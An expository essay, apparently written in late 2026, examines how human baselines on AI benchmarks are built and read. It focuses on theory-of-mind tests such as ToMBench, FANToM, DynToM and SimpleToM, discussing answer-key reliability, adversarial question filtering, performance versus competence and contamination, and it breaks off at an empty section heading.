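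Chen and colleagues reached 99.4% agreement on the answer key for *ToMBench* after discussing their differences. The 20 graduate students, who were not part of that discussion, matched the key 85.4% of the time. Some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable ones that members of Chen's team also favored before the discussion.

Ying and colleagues included *ToMBench*'s ambiguous stories, which require readers to infer what people mean from indirect evidence such as body language. The students had matched the key on 95% of these questions. The Prolific participants matched it on 53%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Much of that 42-point difference could come from the method. The Prolific participants rated every option with a slider, and their highest-rated option counted as their answer. The sample was also small, at 120 answers. Prolific participants may have been less careful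 than graduate students, and they probably saw the English translation, for which Chen and colleagues never measured a human score. Still, on questions from the same set, a model scoring 75% would be 20 points behind the students and 22 points ahead of the Prolific participants.

Other *ToMBench* results are harder to attribute to the answer key. In one story, a robot called Tinklo sways from side to side and sometimes bends to the ground, and the question is what it might be imitating. It can't be imitating a flower, because it lives on a space station without plants and knows nothing about them. Students answered 93.3% of such questions correctly, while the November 2023 version of GPT-4 got 26.7% right in English, about what guessing would achieve. When people who didn't write the questions agree with the key this closely, a large gap probably reflects the model's mistakes.

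An answer key can come from the person whose feelings are in question instead of from onlookers. *AttuneBench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict how people in a conversation described their own emotions and which replies they preferred. In a pilot with seven conversations, three outside annotators chose the preferred reply 50%, 63% and 72% of the time. The models averaged 54%, or 66.5% counting only the best model for each conversation. This key avoids the circularity, but onlookers may score low partly because a transcript shows little of what people feel. The pilot is far too small to rank people against models, as the paper acknowledges.

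In technical subjects, how reliable an answer key appears can depend on who checks it. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), which covers battlefield medicine, reports a review of its labels by two physicians and two medical students. On questions about recognising what an image shows, each physician accepted 69% of the labels and each student accepted 93% or 94%. The students accepted 23 of the 30 labels that at least one physician questioned, so a check by students alone would have found few problems. Doubtful labels may also have made models look worse than they were. Five models averaged 79% on the labels that both physicians accepted and 65% on those that both questioned, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from 0 to 28 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

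Language models increasingly help write the keys too. For *CogToM* (2026), a theory-of-mind benchmark, 42 graduate students in philosophy and AI answered the questions, and the team compared their answers with GPT-5.1's. When the answers differed, the team revised or discarded the question. This finds mistakes with little effort, but it also removes questions that people answered correctly and GPT-5.1 got wrong, the questions that would have produced a gap. GPT-5.1 and models that make similar mistakes would then score closer to people than they should.

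### The Alternative Annotator Test

If no key is trustworthy, a model and a person can both be compared with other people instead. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for this. They designed it for researchers who want to know whether a model can replace human annotators, but it also deals with the circularity problem, because nobody's own answers count towards the standard they have to meet. It works as follows:

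1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. The researcher counts the items on which the model matched the others at least as well as the person did, and the items on which the person matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count for both. Dividing by the number of items gives two rates, *f* for the model and *h* for the person.
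4. A statistical test (a paired *t*-test, or a test suited to small samples if there are fewer than 30 items) checks whether *f* is greater than *h* − *ε*. The allowance *ε* reflects the fact that people cost more than the model.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, then applies a correction, because running several tests makes a false positive more likely.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

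Suppose Ana and Ben label a text "sad", Carl labels it "angry" and the model labels it "sad". If we leave out Carl, the model matches both remaining people and Carl matches neither, so the item counts for the model. If we leave out Ana, she and the model each match Ben but not Carl, so they tie.

The allowance can decide the result. If the model does better than Carl on 20 of 100 items, worse on 15, and the same on 65, then *f* is 85% and *h* is 80%. Without an allowance, that five-point lead is not statistically significant. With an allowance of 10 points, the model wins clearly. A pass can therefore mean only that the model is not much worse than a person. That standard is reasonable for someone deciding whether to pay for more annotators, but a researcher who wants to claim that a model is better than people should set *ε* to zero.

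Calderon and colleagues tried the procedure with six models on ten datasets. Closed models such as GPT-4o passed on eight of the datasets, and open models did worse.

The test treats the other annotators as the standard, so it can't detect a mistake that they all make. A model that is right when most people are wrong would lose. The test also needs several people's answers to each question. *FANToM* had one student per question and *HUME* one or two, which is too few. *PersuasiveToM* had three, the minimum, so its team could run the test on the students' individual answers.

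For questions without a single right answer, Ying and colleagues would go further and keep the whole spread of human answers. If 60% of people call a remark supportive and 40% do not, a model whose answers split the same way would score best. This would suit the remark about the art but would make little sense for arithmetic, where a model should not copy people's mistakes.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

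Even with a perfect answer key, the gap can be misleading if the designers chose the questions by looking at models' answers. Suppose a person and a model each get 60% of 1,000 questions right, and their errors are unrelated. The designers drop the 600 questions that the model answered correctly. On the 400 that remain, the model scores zero and the person still scores 60%, a gap of 60 points between two test-takers who did equally well on the full set. In practice the person's score would fall too, because questions that are hard for models are often hard for people, but usually by less than the model's.

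The best-known benchmark built this way is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, contributed by nearly 1,000 specialists. One question asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a certain bone in a hummingbird supports. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.

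Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. The organisers rejected the question if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers with graduate degrees. The reviewers and organisers narrowed these down to the final set.

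At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8.0%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the benchmark's contributors, describes these low scores as "partially by design". Models scored above zero because their answers vary between attempts, so a model sometimes gets a question right that it failed during selection.

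The *Nature* article also describes a marked gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but its main text gives no human score. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning by language models, states that human experts average over 90% on the benchmark. Nothing in the *Nature* article's results supports that figure, and its meaning is unclear. The person who wrote a question can answer it, and so may other specialists in the same field. But hardly anyone could both translate Palmyrene and answer a question about hummingbird tendons, so any single expert would probably get a very low score on the whole test. A score above 90% could only describe a large panel in which each person answers questions from their own specialism, and someone would still have to test such a panel to establish the figure.

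Keeping only the questions that models get wrong can also raise a benchmark's share of wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors write 10,000 questions and 5% of the keys are wrong. If models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions, this filter removes 7,600 of them and leaves 1,900. It removes almost none of the 500 questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. Expert reviewers can catch some of these errors afterwards.

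There is still a good argument for such filtering. By the time the exam was released, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, the older test of academic knowledge. If two models score 96% and 98% on 1,000 questions, only 20 questions separate them, and errors in the key could account for that. If they score 30% and 50% on 1,000 harder questions, the difference is 200 questions, which a few errors in the key could not explain. Questions that every model answers correctly also cost money to write and run, but don't help distinguish better models from worse ones.

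Most models scored near zero when the exam launched, so it was not very informative about them. The *Nature* article warns against reading much into small changes at that level. The exam became more useful as models improved. Among models tested after the exam's release, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

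Fable 5.2 could use tools, so its score isn't directly comparable with o1's 8.0%. The original filter removed questions that earlier models could answer but wasn't applied to newer models, whose developers also had access to the public questions. The organisers keep a separate private set to check whether models have simply learned the published ones. Even so, a rise of 66 points in less than two years is far too large for these differences to fully explain, and models have clearly become much better at this kind of question. Without a measured human baseline, the exam can't show whether Fable 5.2 is ahead of human experts or behind them.

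## What does a gap to a frontier model show, and how long does it last?

Suppose a model scores 20 points below a well-chosen group of people on a benchmark with a sound answer key. The score measures the model's performance on these questions under these conditions. Researchers have to infer its competence, which is the underlying ability. A model can perform below its competence because the answer format is awkward, for instance, or above it because the questions contain clues that let it answer without the ability.

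Psychologists have long needed this distinction to study children. In 1960, Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a child who called his toy fish a "fis" but objected when an adult did the same. He could hear the difference between "fis" and "fish", although he couldn't yet say "fish".

### When a model can do more than its score suggests

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that a comparison is fair only if people and machines work under matching constraints. Researchers can give the machine human limits, for example by blurring the edges of an image, because human vision is sharp only near the centre. They can also give people the machine's limits. Image-recognition programs that must pick a label from a fixed list confidently label some meaningless patterns as everyday objects, which seems very unlike human vision.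 When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose between the machine's label and another one, people usually chose the machine's. If neither approach works, Firestone suggests testing the same ability with different tasks, one suited to people and one to machines.

This goes further than Burnell and colleagues' recommendation to give people and models identical instructions, because identical instructions can be harder for one side to use. It also rules out the common practice of preparing people for a test but not the model.

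Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that language models did worse than people, and sometimes worse than chance, on the hardest sentences in a test of nested grammar. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although the plural "cabinets" comes just before it. But the people had received instructions and practised with feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen added a short prompt with a few example sentences, and large models then outperformed people, even on sentences with more nesting than people had faced. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

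The original gap therefore reflected a difference in preparation. In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against treating a model's failure as proof of a missing ability without checking for such obstacles, or dismissing its success because it reached the answer differently from a human. They recommend combining behavioural tests with studies of what happens inside the model.

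*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, with models that answer more directly. On one test, Hi-ToM, the hardest questions involve four levels of belief, asking what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks, and so on. Wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, clustered among responses 8,000 to 10,000 characters long. The team concluded that long deliberation harms social reasoning.

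However, wherever the settings allowed it, the team also limited responses to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 8,000 characters in English. Some long responses may have hit that limit before reaching an answer. Qwen3-8B's reasoning version scored 48.1% on Hi-ToM, but 70.6% when the team cut off its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. That improvement fits the team's explanation, but it could also have occurred because the longer responses had been running out of space.

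The cause of a failure makes no difference to someone who relies on the answer. If a model drafts a message that wrongly assumes Kailey has heard about the golden retriever, the message is wrong whether the model lacks social understanding or the prompt was poorly worded. Performance in normal use is the right measure for deciding whether a product is good enough today.

The cause of a gap matters for predicting later performance. If a few examples in the prompt fix a failure, another user may never see it, and the next version of the model may not have it. A failure caused by a lack of ability is more likely to recur in a different form. In safety testing, a model's failure to help with a dangerous task is not reassuring if it would have succeeded with a better prompt.

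### When a model can do less than its score suggests

Kim and colleagues designed *FANToM* to catch models that score well on theory-of-mind questions without having theory of mind. They call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it answers some questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. In June 2023, GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning scored 90.3% when asked, for each character, whether that person knew a piece of information, but only 36.4% when asked to list the people who knew it.

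Part of the drop comes from the scoring. A list earns credit only if it is right about every character, and there are almost four characters per question. If we treat the 90.3% as accuracy per character and the errors as independent, GPT-4 should have gotten about 68% of the lists right. The remaining difference of more than 30 points suggests its answers depended on the question's wording.

OpenAI's older InstructGPT chose the right belief in 17.7% of the two-option questions, where random guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues had deliberately written wrong answers that shared many words with the conversation, and InstructGPT seems to have favoured answers that repeated those words. The same tendency would have produced a very high score on a benchmark whose right answers shared the most words with the text.

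Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) exposed a similar weakness by changing details in well-known stories. In one story, a woman who can't see inside a bag of popcorn reads its label, "chocolate", and believes that it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted her belief. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it contained chocolate. It also failed when she couldn't read the label. Anyone who works out what the woman can see and read should handle these changes easily, but a system that has learned how such stories usually end will get them wrong.

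Newer models are harder to fool this way. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's principles, because the published ones could have been in the models' training data. Graders gave full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning and half marks for a near miss. The table separates four stories that nearly every model failed from the other ten.

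| Model | Ten stories | Four stories with the object in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 0% |

Reasoning made Claude more reliable on the ten stories. In one of them, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label, then reversed its answer when asked why, and still earned half marks. De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning mostly helps models find answers they could already reach, and this example supports that claim. But the evidence is thin because each type of change appears in only two stories.

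In the other four stories, the object moves while a character is away but is in plain view when the character returns. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The expected answer is that Adu will see the flower on the suitcase. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

This could be the shortcut that Ullman found, even though the model no longer used it elsewhere. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the stories are hard because solving them requires picturing the room. The stories may also be ambiguous, since Adu could reasonably glance at the chest before noticing the suitcase. The study has no human baseline, so we can't tell how many people would give the expected answer.

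Models can also be sensitive to text that accompanies the options. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that selects from a list of answers instead of writing text, on 249 questions it had already answered correctly, this time with reasons attached to the options. When each reason supported the option it was attached to, Jev scored 99.0%. When the right answer's reason was swapped with a wrong answer's, it scored 25.3%. Neutral text had almost no effect, so the extra length did not cause the drop. Misplaced reasons might mislead many people too, but again there is no human score for comparison.

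### A large gap on one kind of question

A single average can hide a model's strengths as well as its weaknesses. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DynToM, which follows pairs of characters through five connected scenes. Some questions ask what a character believes, feels, intends or does in one scene. Others ask whether, why or how these change between scenes. In one example, John goes from feeling inferior to feeling respected because Beverly praises his expertise.

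Ten graduate students, none of whom had helped to check the benchmark, answered questions about 330 of its 1,100 stories. They averaged 77.7%, while GPT-4o scored 64.0%. The breakdown gives a different picture:

| Subject | One scene: students | One scene: GPT-4o | Change: students | Change: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 83.8 | 80.9 | 77.6 | 44.5 |
| Emotion | 89.5 | 91.7 | 78.7 | 45.8 |
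| Intention | 79.0 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 51.9 |
| Action | 76.7 | 95.1 | 76.3 | 55.6 |

GPT-4o led on three of the four subjects on questions about one scene, but trailed by 21 to 33 points on all four on questions about change. The overall gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, 72% of which are about change. Weighting the eight columns of results equally would reduce the gap from about 14 points to 10.

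Unusually for a benchmark of this kind, Xiao and colleagues report how much the students varied. On questions about actions in one scene, the students' scores had a standard deviation of 25.8 points. With ten students, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 58% to 95%, which just includes GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o's leads on emotion and intention are also within the margin of error, but its deficits on questions about change are much larger than that margin.

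GPT-4o's apparent strength on single scenes may also come partly from the answer key. GPT-4-Turbo, a closely related model, generated a plan of each character's beliefs, feelings, intentions and actions, which served as the key, and then wrote dialogue to match. Human annotators checked the stories and questions, but GPT-4o may still have recognised GPT-4-Turbo's phrasing more easily than the students did.

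The failures on change seem to have more than one cause. With seven scenes instead of five, GPT-4o correctly answered 26% of questions about the change from the third scene to the fourth. Removing the scenes after the fourth raised the score to 47%. Models often have trouble using information from the middle of a long text, whatever its subject, which probably accounts for part of the gap. But length doesn't explain all of the failures, because GPT-4o still got about half of these questions wrong in the shortened stories.

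The paper's abstract gives a larger gap of 44.7 points between the students and the average of all ten models. That average includes DeepSeek-V2, which scored 7.2%. On questions about a character's belief in one scene, the options include three other facts about the scene and the character's beliefs in the other four scenes, so there should be about eight options. Guessing would score about 12.5%, but DeepSeek-V2 scored 6.5% on these questions. Even a complete lack of social understanding wouldn't explain a score below chance. DeepSeek-V2 may have been giving answers in the wrong format, since only an exact match with the right option counted.

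### Tasks that people find obvious

DynToM's questions about change are fairly hard, but models can also fail on tasks that seem trivial to people. *CogToM* adapts 46 kinds of task from psychology and compares 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1. The best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% overall. On tasks about what another person can see, where guessing would score 25%, the models averaged less than 30%. *CogToM* reports 100% agreement between human annotators on these tasks and compares the result to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle most with what people find easiest.

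The contrast is weaker than it looks. Of the two such tasks, one involves identifying pictures and has 93.6% agreement in the paper's annotation table. The other asks how a layout looks from someone else's position, and it did not go through the annotation stage. The team made its 300 questions by using a script to replace the object names in five examples, so a model that misunderstood one layout could fail dozens of nearly identical questions.

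All the models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. This severely limits them on questions about how a room looks from the other side, which people usually need a moment to work out. The annotators were free to take that time. Firestone's argument applies here, and a fairer test would let the models reason or give people only a second or two.

The preference task provides better evidence, because the annotators did agree on every question. It tests whether someone understands that another person may enjoy a food that they themselves dislike. Models averaged about 60%, but this average also includes old and small models such as Llama-2-7B, which scored below 20%. GPT-5.1 scored more than 80% overall, but it too had an odd pattern of scores, one that would be very unusual in a person. It scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions and only 62% on questions about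 whether someone who has not seen something can know about it, which children learn earlier.

### What newer models score

Many published gaps were measured with models that are no longer close to the frontier. *PersuasiveToM*, for example, compared its students with GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and with models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). These were reasonable choices for a university team with a limited budget, but a reader in late 2026 needs newer results.

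| Benchmark | Students | Model in the original paper | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 85.4% | GPT-4: 75.3% | o3: 81.8% |
| FANToM, whole sets | 87.5% | GPT-4: 26.6% | o1-preview: 44.4% |
| PersuasiveToM | 78.0% to 100%, by question type | GPT-4o: 46.0% to 98.8% | None published |

The *ToMBench* gap has mostly closed. Gong and colleagues report 81.8% for OpenAI's o3, 80.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 79.7% for GPT-4o. The students lead the best of these models by less than four points, compared with ten in the original paper. The comparison is rough, because the students took the Chinese version and the newer average may weight the eight tasks differently. We also don't know how much the 20 students' scores varied, so a lead this small could easily be due to which students signed up.

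In a more recent study, from October 2026, Chung and colleagues reported lower scores. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 73.8% on 730 of *ToMBench*'s English questions, while the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 75.1%. The older model also scored higher on five of the study's other eight benchmarks. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become worse at understanding people over those three years. The models had to reply with the label of an option, which may have kept the newer one from reasoning first. These scores are therefore a poor guide to the best that a 2026 model can do.

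Chung and colleagues also report *FANToM* scores of 72.2% for GPT-5.6-Luna and 77.6% for GPT-3.5. These can't be compared with the students' 87.5%, which required every answer in a set to be right. Their study scored each question separately and used only two-option questions. It has about 28 questions per conversation, so it probably includes the yes-or-no questions that the students skipped.

The newest published scores for whole sets come from a 2025 paper by some of *FANToM*'s designers, and de Haan and colleagues reproduce those scores. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.4%, DeepSeek-R1 37.9% and GPT-4o 11.1%. The small reasoning model o3-mini never exceeded 1.9%, although it came out after o1-preview. The percentages suggest a sample of about 54 sets, of which o1-preview would have answered 24 correctly. Its 95% interval would be about 32% to 58%, still well below the students' 72% to 95%.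 But the models had to answer extra questions in each set, so the true gap is smaller than the measured 43 points.

There appear to be no later scores for *PersuasiveToM*. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) surveys the field's benchmarks and describes this one, but gives no newer results. The leading models of late 2026 also seem to have no published scores on any of the three benchmarks. It is reasonable to guess that these models do better than GPT-4o, but nobody has shown by how much, or whether the students would still outscore them.

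### One model name, several scores

Even an up-to-date score can depend on when and how someone ran the test. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4 in June and October 2023 under the same version name, gpt-4-0613. Its score on whole sets fell from 26.6% to 14.8% with step-by-step reasoning and from 12.3% to 4.1% without it. The benchmark has hundreds of sets, so these drops are too large to be due to chance. The cause is difficult to establish because outsiders can't see what a company changes behind a model's name.

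Scoring whole sets made the change larger. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's score on yes-or-no questions about who had the information fell only from 92.1% to 91.3%, while its score for listing those people fell from 63.6% to 46.4%.

A model's settings can matter as much as the date. On Hi-ToM, Gong and colleagues found that o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. That 14.5-point difference is larger than the gap between people and GPT-4o on DynToM, though the limit on response length might explain some of it. A claim that "o3 trails people by ten points" means little without the setting, and careful researchers would report results for several settings.

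### How long do gaps last?

Some gaps close quickly. Models passed the human score on *SuperGLUE* less than two years after its release, and the top score on *Humanity's Last Exam* rose from 8% to 74% in about the same time. Progress on the benchmarks with student baselines has varied. On *ToMBench*, the gap shrank by almost two thirds between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and o3, released in April 2025. On *FANToM*, the best model was still far behind the students in the 2025 results, the newest for whole question sets.

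How long a gap lasts therefore depends more on its cause than on its size. A gap caused by missing instructions can disappear as soon as the instructions are added, as in Lampinen's re-test. One caused by models losing track of a long text may shrink as developers improve long-text handling, even without any work on social reasoning. A gap in social understanding itself might last longer, but few of these studies separate it from the other causes.

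Some old gaps may remain. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on a task for young children, which shows that a weakness can persist in a model that is excellent at harder questions. It is sensible to report an old result in the past tense, with the model's name and the date. For example, "GPT-4o trailed ten graduate students on DynToM in 2025" will stay true even if the broader claim that "language models can't track changing mental states" is already false.

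### What does it mean to pass a human baseline?

A model that passes a human baseline has agreed with the answer key more often than a particular group of people did under the conditions of the test. This refutes any claim that models can't do such tasks at all, and if the tasks resemble real work, as in the accounting study, it is also some evidence of what the model can do in practice. It does not establish that the model has the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

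One reason is contamination, where a model's training data include the test questions or close copies. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and gets a share *a* of the remaining questions right, it scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. A model with a true accuracy of 75% that has memorised a fifth of the answers would score 80%.

*ToMBench* used questions written from scratch so that models would not have seen them in training, and this probably worked for the models it tested. But it published the questions in 2024, before OpenAI released o3. For memorisation alone to explain the rise from GPT-4's 75.3% to o3's 81.8%, o3 would need to have memorised about 26% of the answers. There is no evidence that it did, but without a fresh set of questions we can't tell how much of the rise is real improvement.

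Familiar formats can help a model even if the exact questions are new. *CogToM* compared task types used in earlier benchmarks with new types. Average accuracy per question was mostly between 90% and 100% for the familiar types, but below 60% for many of the new ones. Models may have practised the familiar types in training, but the difference would also appear if the designers had picked new types because they were harder.

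Familiarity can also lower a score. The story about Adu's flower closely resembles a standard false-belief story, and Claude gave the standard answer. When researchers change a question to test for contamination, the model can no longer rely on a memorised answer, and its memory of the original question may also mislead it. A low score on altered questions therefore doesn't by itself show that the model would fail on completely unfamiliar ones.

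The new stories from de Haan and colleagues are some of the best evidence that progress since 2023 is more than memorisation. No model could have been trained on them, yet the reasoning models scored 85% or more on the ten where the object was not in plain view. Nearly all the models had perfect scores on the original Sally-Anne stories and close variants, but those scores are much less informative because the test is famous.

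Passing a baseline also doesn't show whether the model reaches its answers as people do. Cuzzolin cites research suggesting that models may solve current tests without the human-like simulation of mental states that the tests were designed to measure. On Millière and Rathkopf's view, such a model could still have a theory of mind, because an unfamiliar method could be a real ability, though some readers will conclude that it has none. Changing the stories to see whether the method keeps working is a practical way to make progress on this disagreement. Ullman's changes showed that GPT-3.5's method was brittle, and the later results show a sturdier one with some odd failures.

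A model can also differ from people by making fewer mistakes. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a 2007 false-belief task by the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, in which adults estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. Adults who knew where the object was sometimes let that knowledge influence their estimates, although the character didn't share it. GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave a probability of about 100% to the place where the character had left the object. GPT-4o showed the opposite of the human bias, giving that place 43% when it had not been told the object's new location and about 77% when it had.

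GPT-5 did better than the adults at predicting what someone with a false belief will do. But its answers are a worse stand-in for adults' answers in an experiment, because they lack a mistake that adults make. A paper therefore has to state whether it is measuring correct answers or resemblance to people.

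## Do social-reasoning tests show how well a model deals with people?

If a model scores 20 points below people on questions about a dialogue, a reader might conclude that it would also be worse than people at comforting a friend, settling a dispute or selling a house. By the same reasoning, a model that scored 20 points above people would be better at all three.

This is a question of construct validity. Inferring social ability from a test score takes three steps, and each can fail. The first is from observing other people's conversation, as the test-taker does, to taking part in one. The second is from answering a set question, often by choosing from a list, to deciding what to say or do. The third is from one kind of question to social ability as a whole. A gap between humans and models on *PersuasiveToM* or *ToMBench* is good evidence about how well a model deals with people only if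 all three steps hold.

### Is theory of mind one ability?

Psychologists have developed dozens of theory-of-mind tasks since the term appeared in 1978. In some, people identify emotions from photographs of eyes. Others measure reaction times or include questions about hints and false beliefs. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, describe theory of mind as a set of connected notions rather than a single ability. On that view, someone can be good at one task and mediocre at another.

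The correlation between two tests measures how well scores on one predict scores on the other. It is 0 if the scores have no linear relationship and 1 if they have a perfect one. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.3 and scores on both follow a bell curve. If someone beats 84% of people on the first test, the best prediction is that they will beat about 62% on the second. The first test therefore gives some information about the second, but not enough to be a good way to choose a counsellor.

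Psychologists also disagree about which tasks test theory of mind at all. Quesque and Rossetti (2020) proposed criteria for validating such tests, and *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) cites *ToMBench* as a benchmark that could follow those criteria more closely. For example, a solver can answer questions about true beliefs without considering what the character knows. If Sally saw Anne move the marble, the solver can say where Sally will look just by reporting where the marble is.

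### The same score can mean different things

Even a test that works well for people may measure something else in a model. Strachan and colleagues tested 1,907 people across several experiments, far more than took part in any of the student baselines. In the main experiment, about 50 people took each of five tests, which covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories" about behaviour such as misdirection.

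GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, and worse only on faux pas. Both were nearly perfect on false beliefs. Llama 2-70B did worse than people on irony, hints and strange stories but better on faux pas, with a perfect score in 14 of its 15 runs.

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa arrives, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the answer scored as correct is no. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but it tended to answer that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5's 349 responses to such questions were that the speaker knew.

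When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every question correctly. It had scored low before because it avoided committing to an answer, which the team suggests might be a side effect of training models not to make things up.

Llama 2's perfect score had a different problem. In the original stories the speaker never knows, so a model that always assumes ignorance gets every answer right. The team wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker probably didn't know, probably did know, or might or might not have known, and gave them to the models and 900 more people. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to fit the version. Llama 2 answered much the same way whether the story implied that the speaker knew or gave no indication, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one.

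On the original test, Llama 2 ranked above people and GPT-4 below them, but of the two models, only GPT-4 followed the stories. GPT-4's caution could still matter in a conversation, because someone who asks a friend whether Lisa meant to be rude usually wants a best guess. When the story gave no indication either way, 42 of GPT-4's 90 answers (47%) expressed uncertainty, compared with 28 of 303 (9%) from people.

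False-belief questions may also pose different difficulties for people and models. To predict where Sally will look, people have to set aside their own knowledge of where the marble is. Strachan and colleagues suggest that this step is easier for a model because it has no viewpoint of its own to set aside. If so, a perfect score would be less impressive from a model than from a child.

The team also gave altered false-belief stories like Ullman's to the GPT models and to 757 people. The models did badly, as in Ullman's study, but people also failed on half of the alterations. A model's failure on an altered story is therefore weak evidence that it reasons differently from people, unless people have been tested on the same story.

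*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes another way to study what these tests measure. Researchers use a language model's word predictions to estimate how strongly patterns in text favour each answer to a false-belief story. They then check whether what the character knows still affects people's answers after accounting for those patterns. If it does, people are probably using something beyond the patterns, while a model that gives the same answers might be using only the patterns.

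### From stating a belief to using it

Dealing with people takes more than stating what they believe. Gu and colleagues used 1,147 two-sentence stories to test whether models also use such knowledge. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The correct answers are that she is unaware, will pay, and is behaving reasonably, because she can't see into the can.

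Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

All five models nearly always answered correctly that Mary was unaware of the mould, but they often failed to use that fact in their other answers. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, far below chance, because it usually judged Mary as if she knew about the mould. This counts against the idea that models have nothing to set aside when judging what someone else knows, because they seem to have treated facts from the story as things Mary knew.

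Part of the drop on the last question may come from the wording, since "reasonable" could refer to the outcome, and buying mouldy chips is a bad one. But wording can't explain the errors on the second question. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. It made the same mistake after reasoning step by step, because its reasoning left out whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

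Reminding the models of their own answer to the first question raised their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o improved too but reached only 42.2% on judgement. Claude could evidently draw the right conclusion when reminded of the relevant fact, but someone chatting with a model would rarely think to provide the reminder.

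Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do. The selection of stories somewhat favours people, because the team kept only the 1,147 out of 3,600 that three crowdworkers all judged valid in every respect. This could widen the gap between people and models, but it doesn't explain why the same model does so much worse on the second and third questions than on the first.

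### From answering to acting

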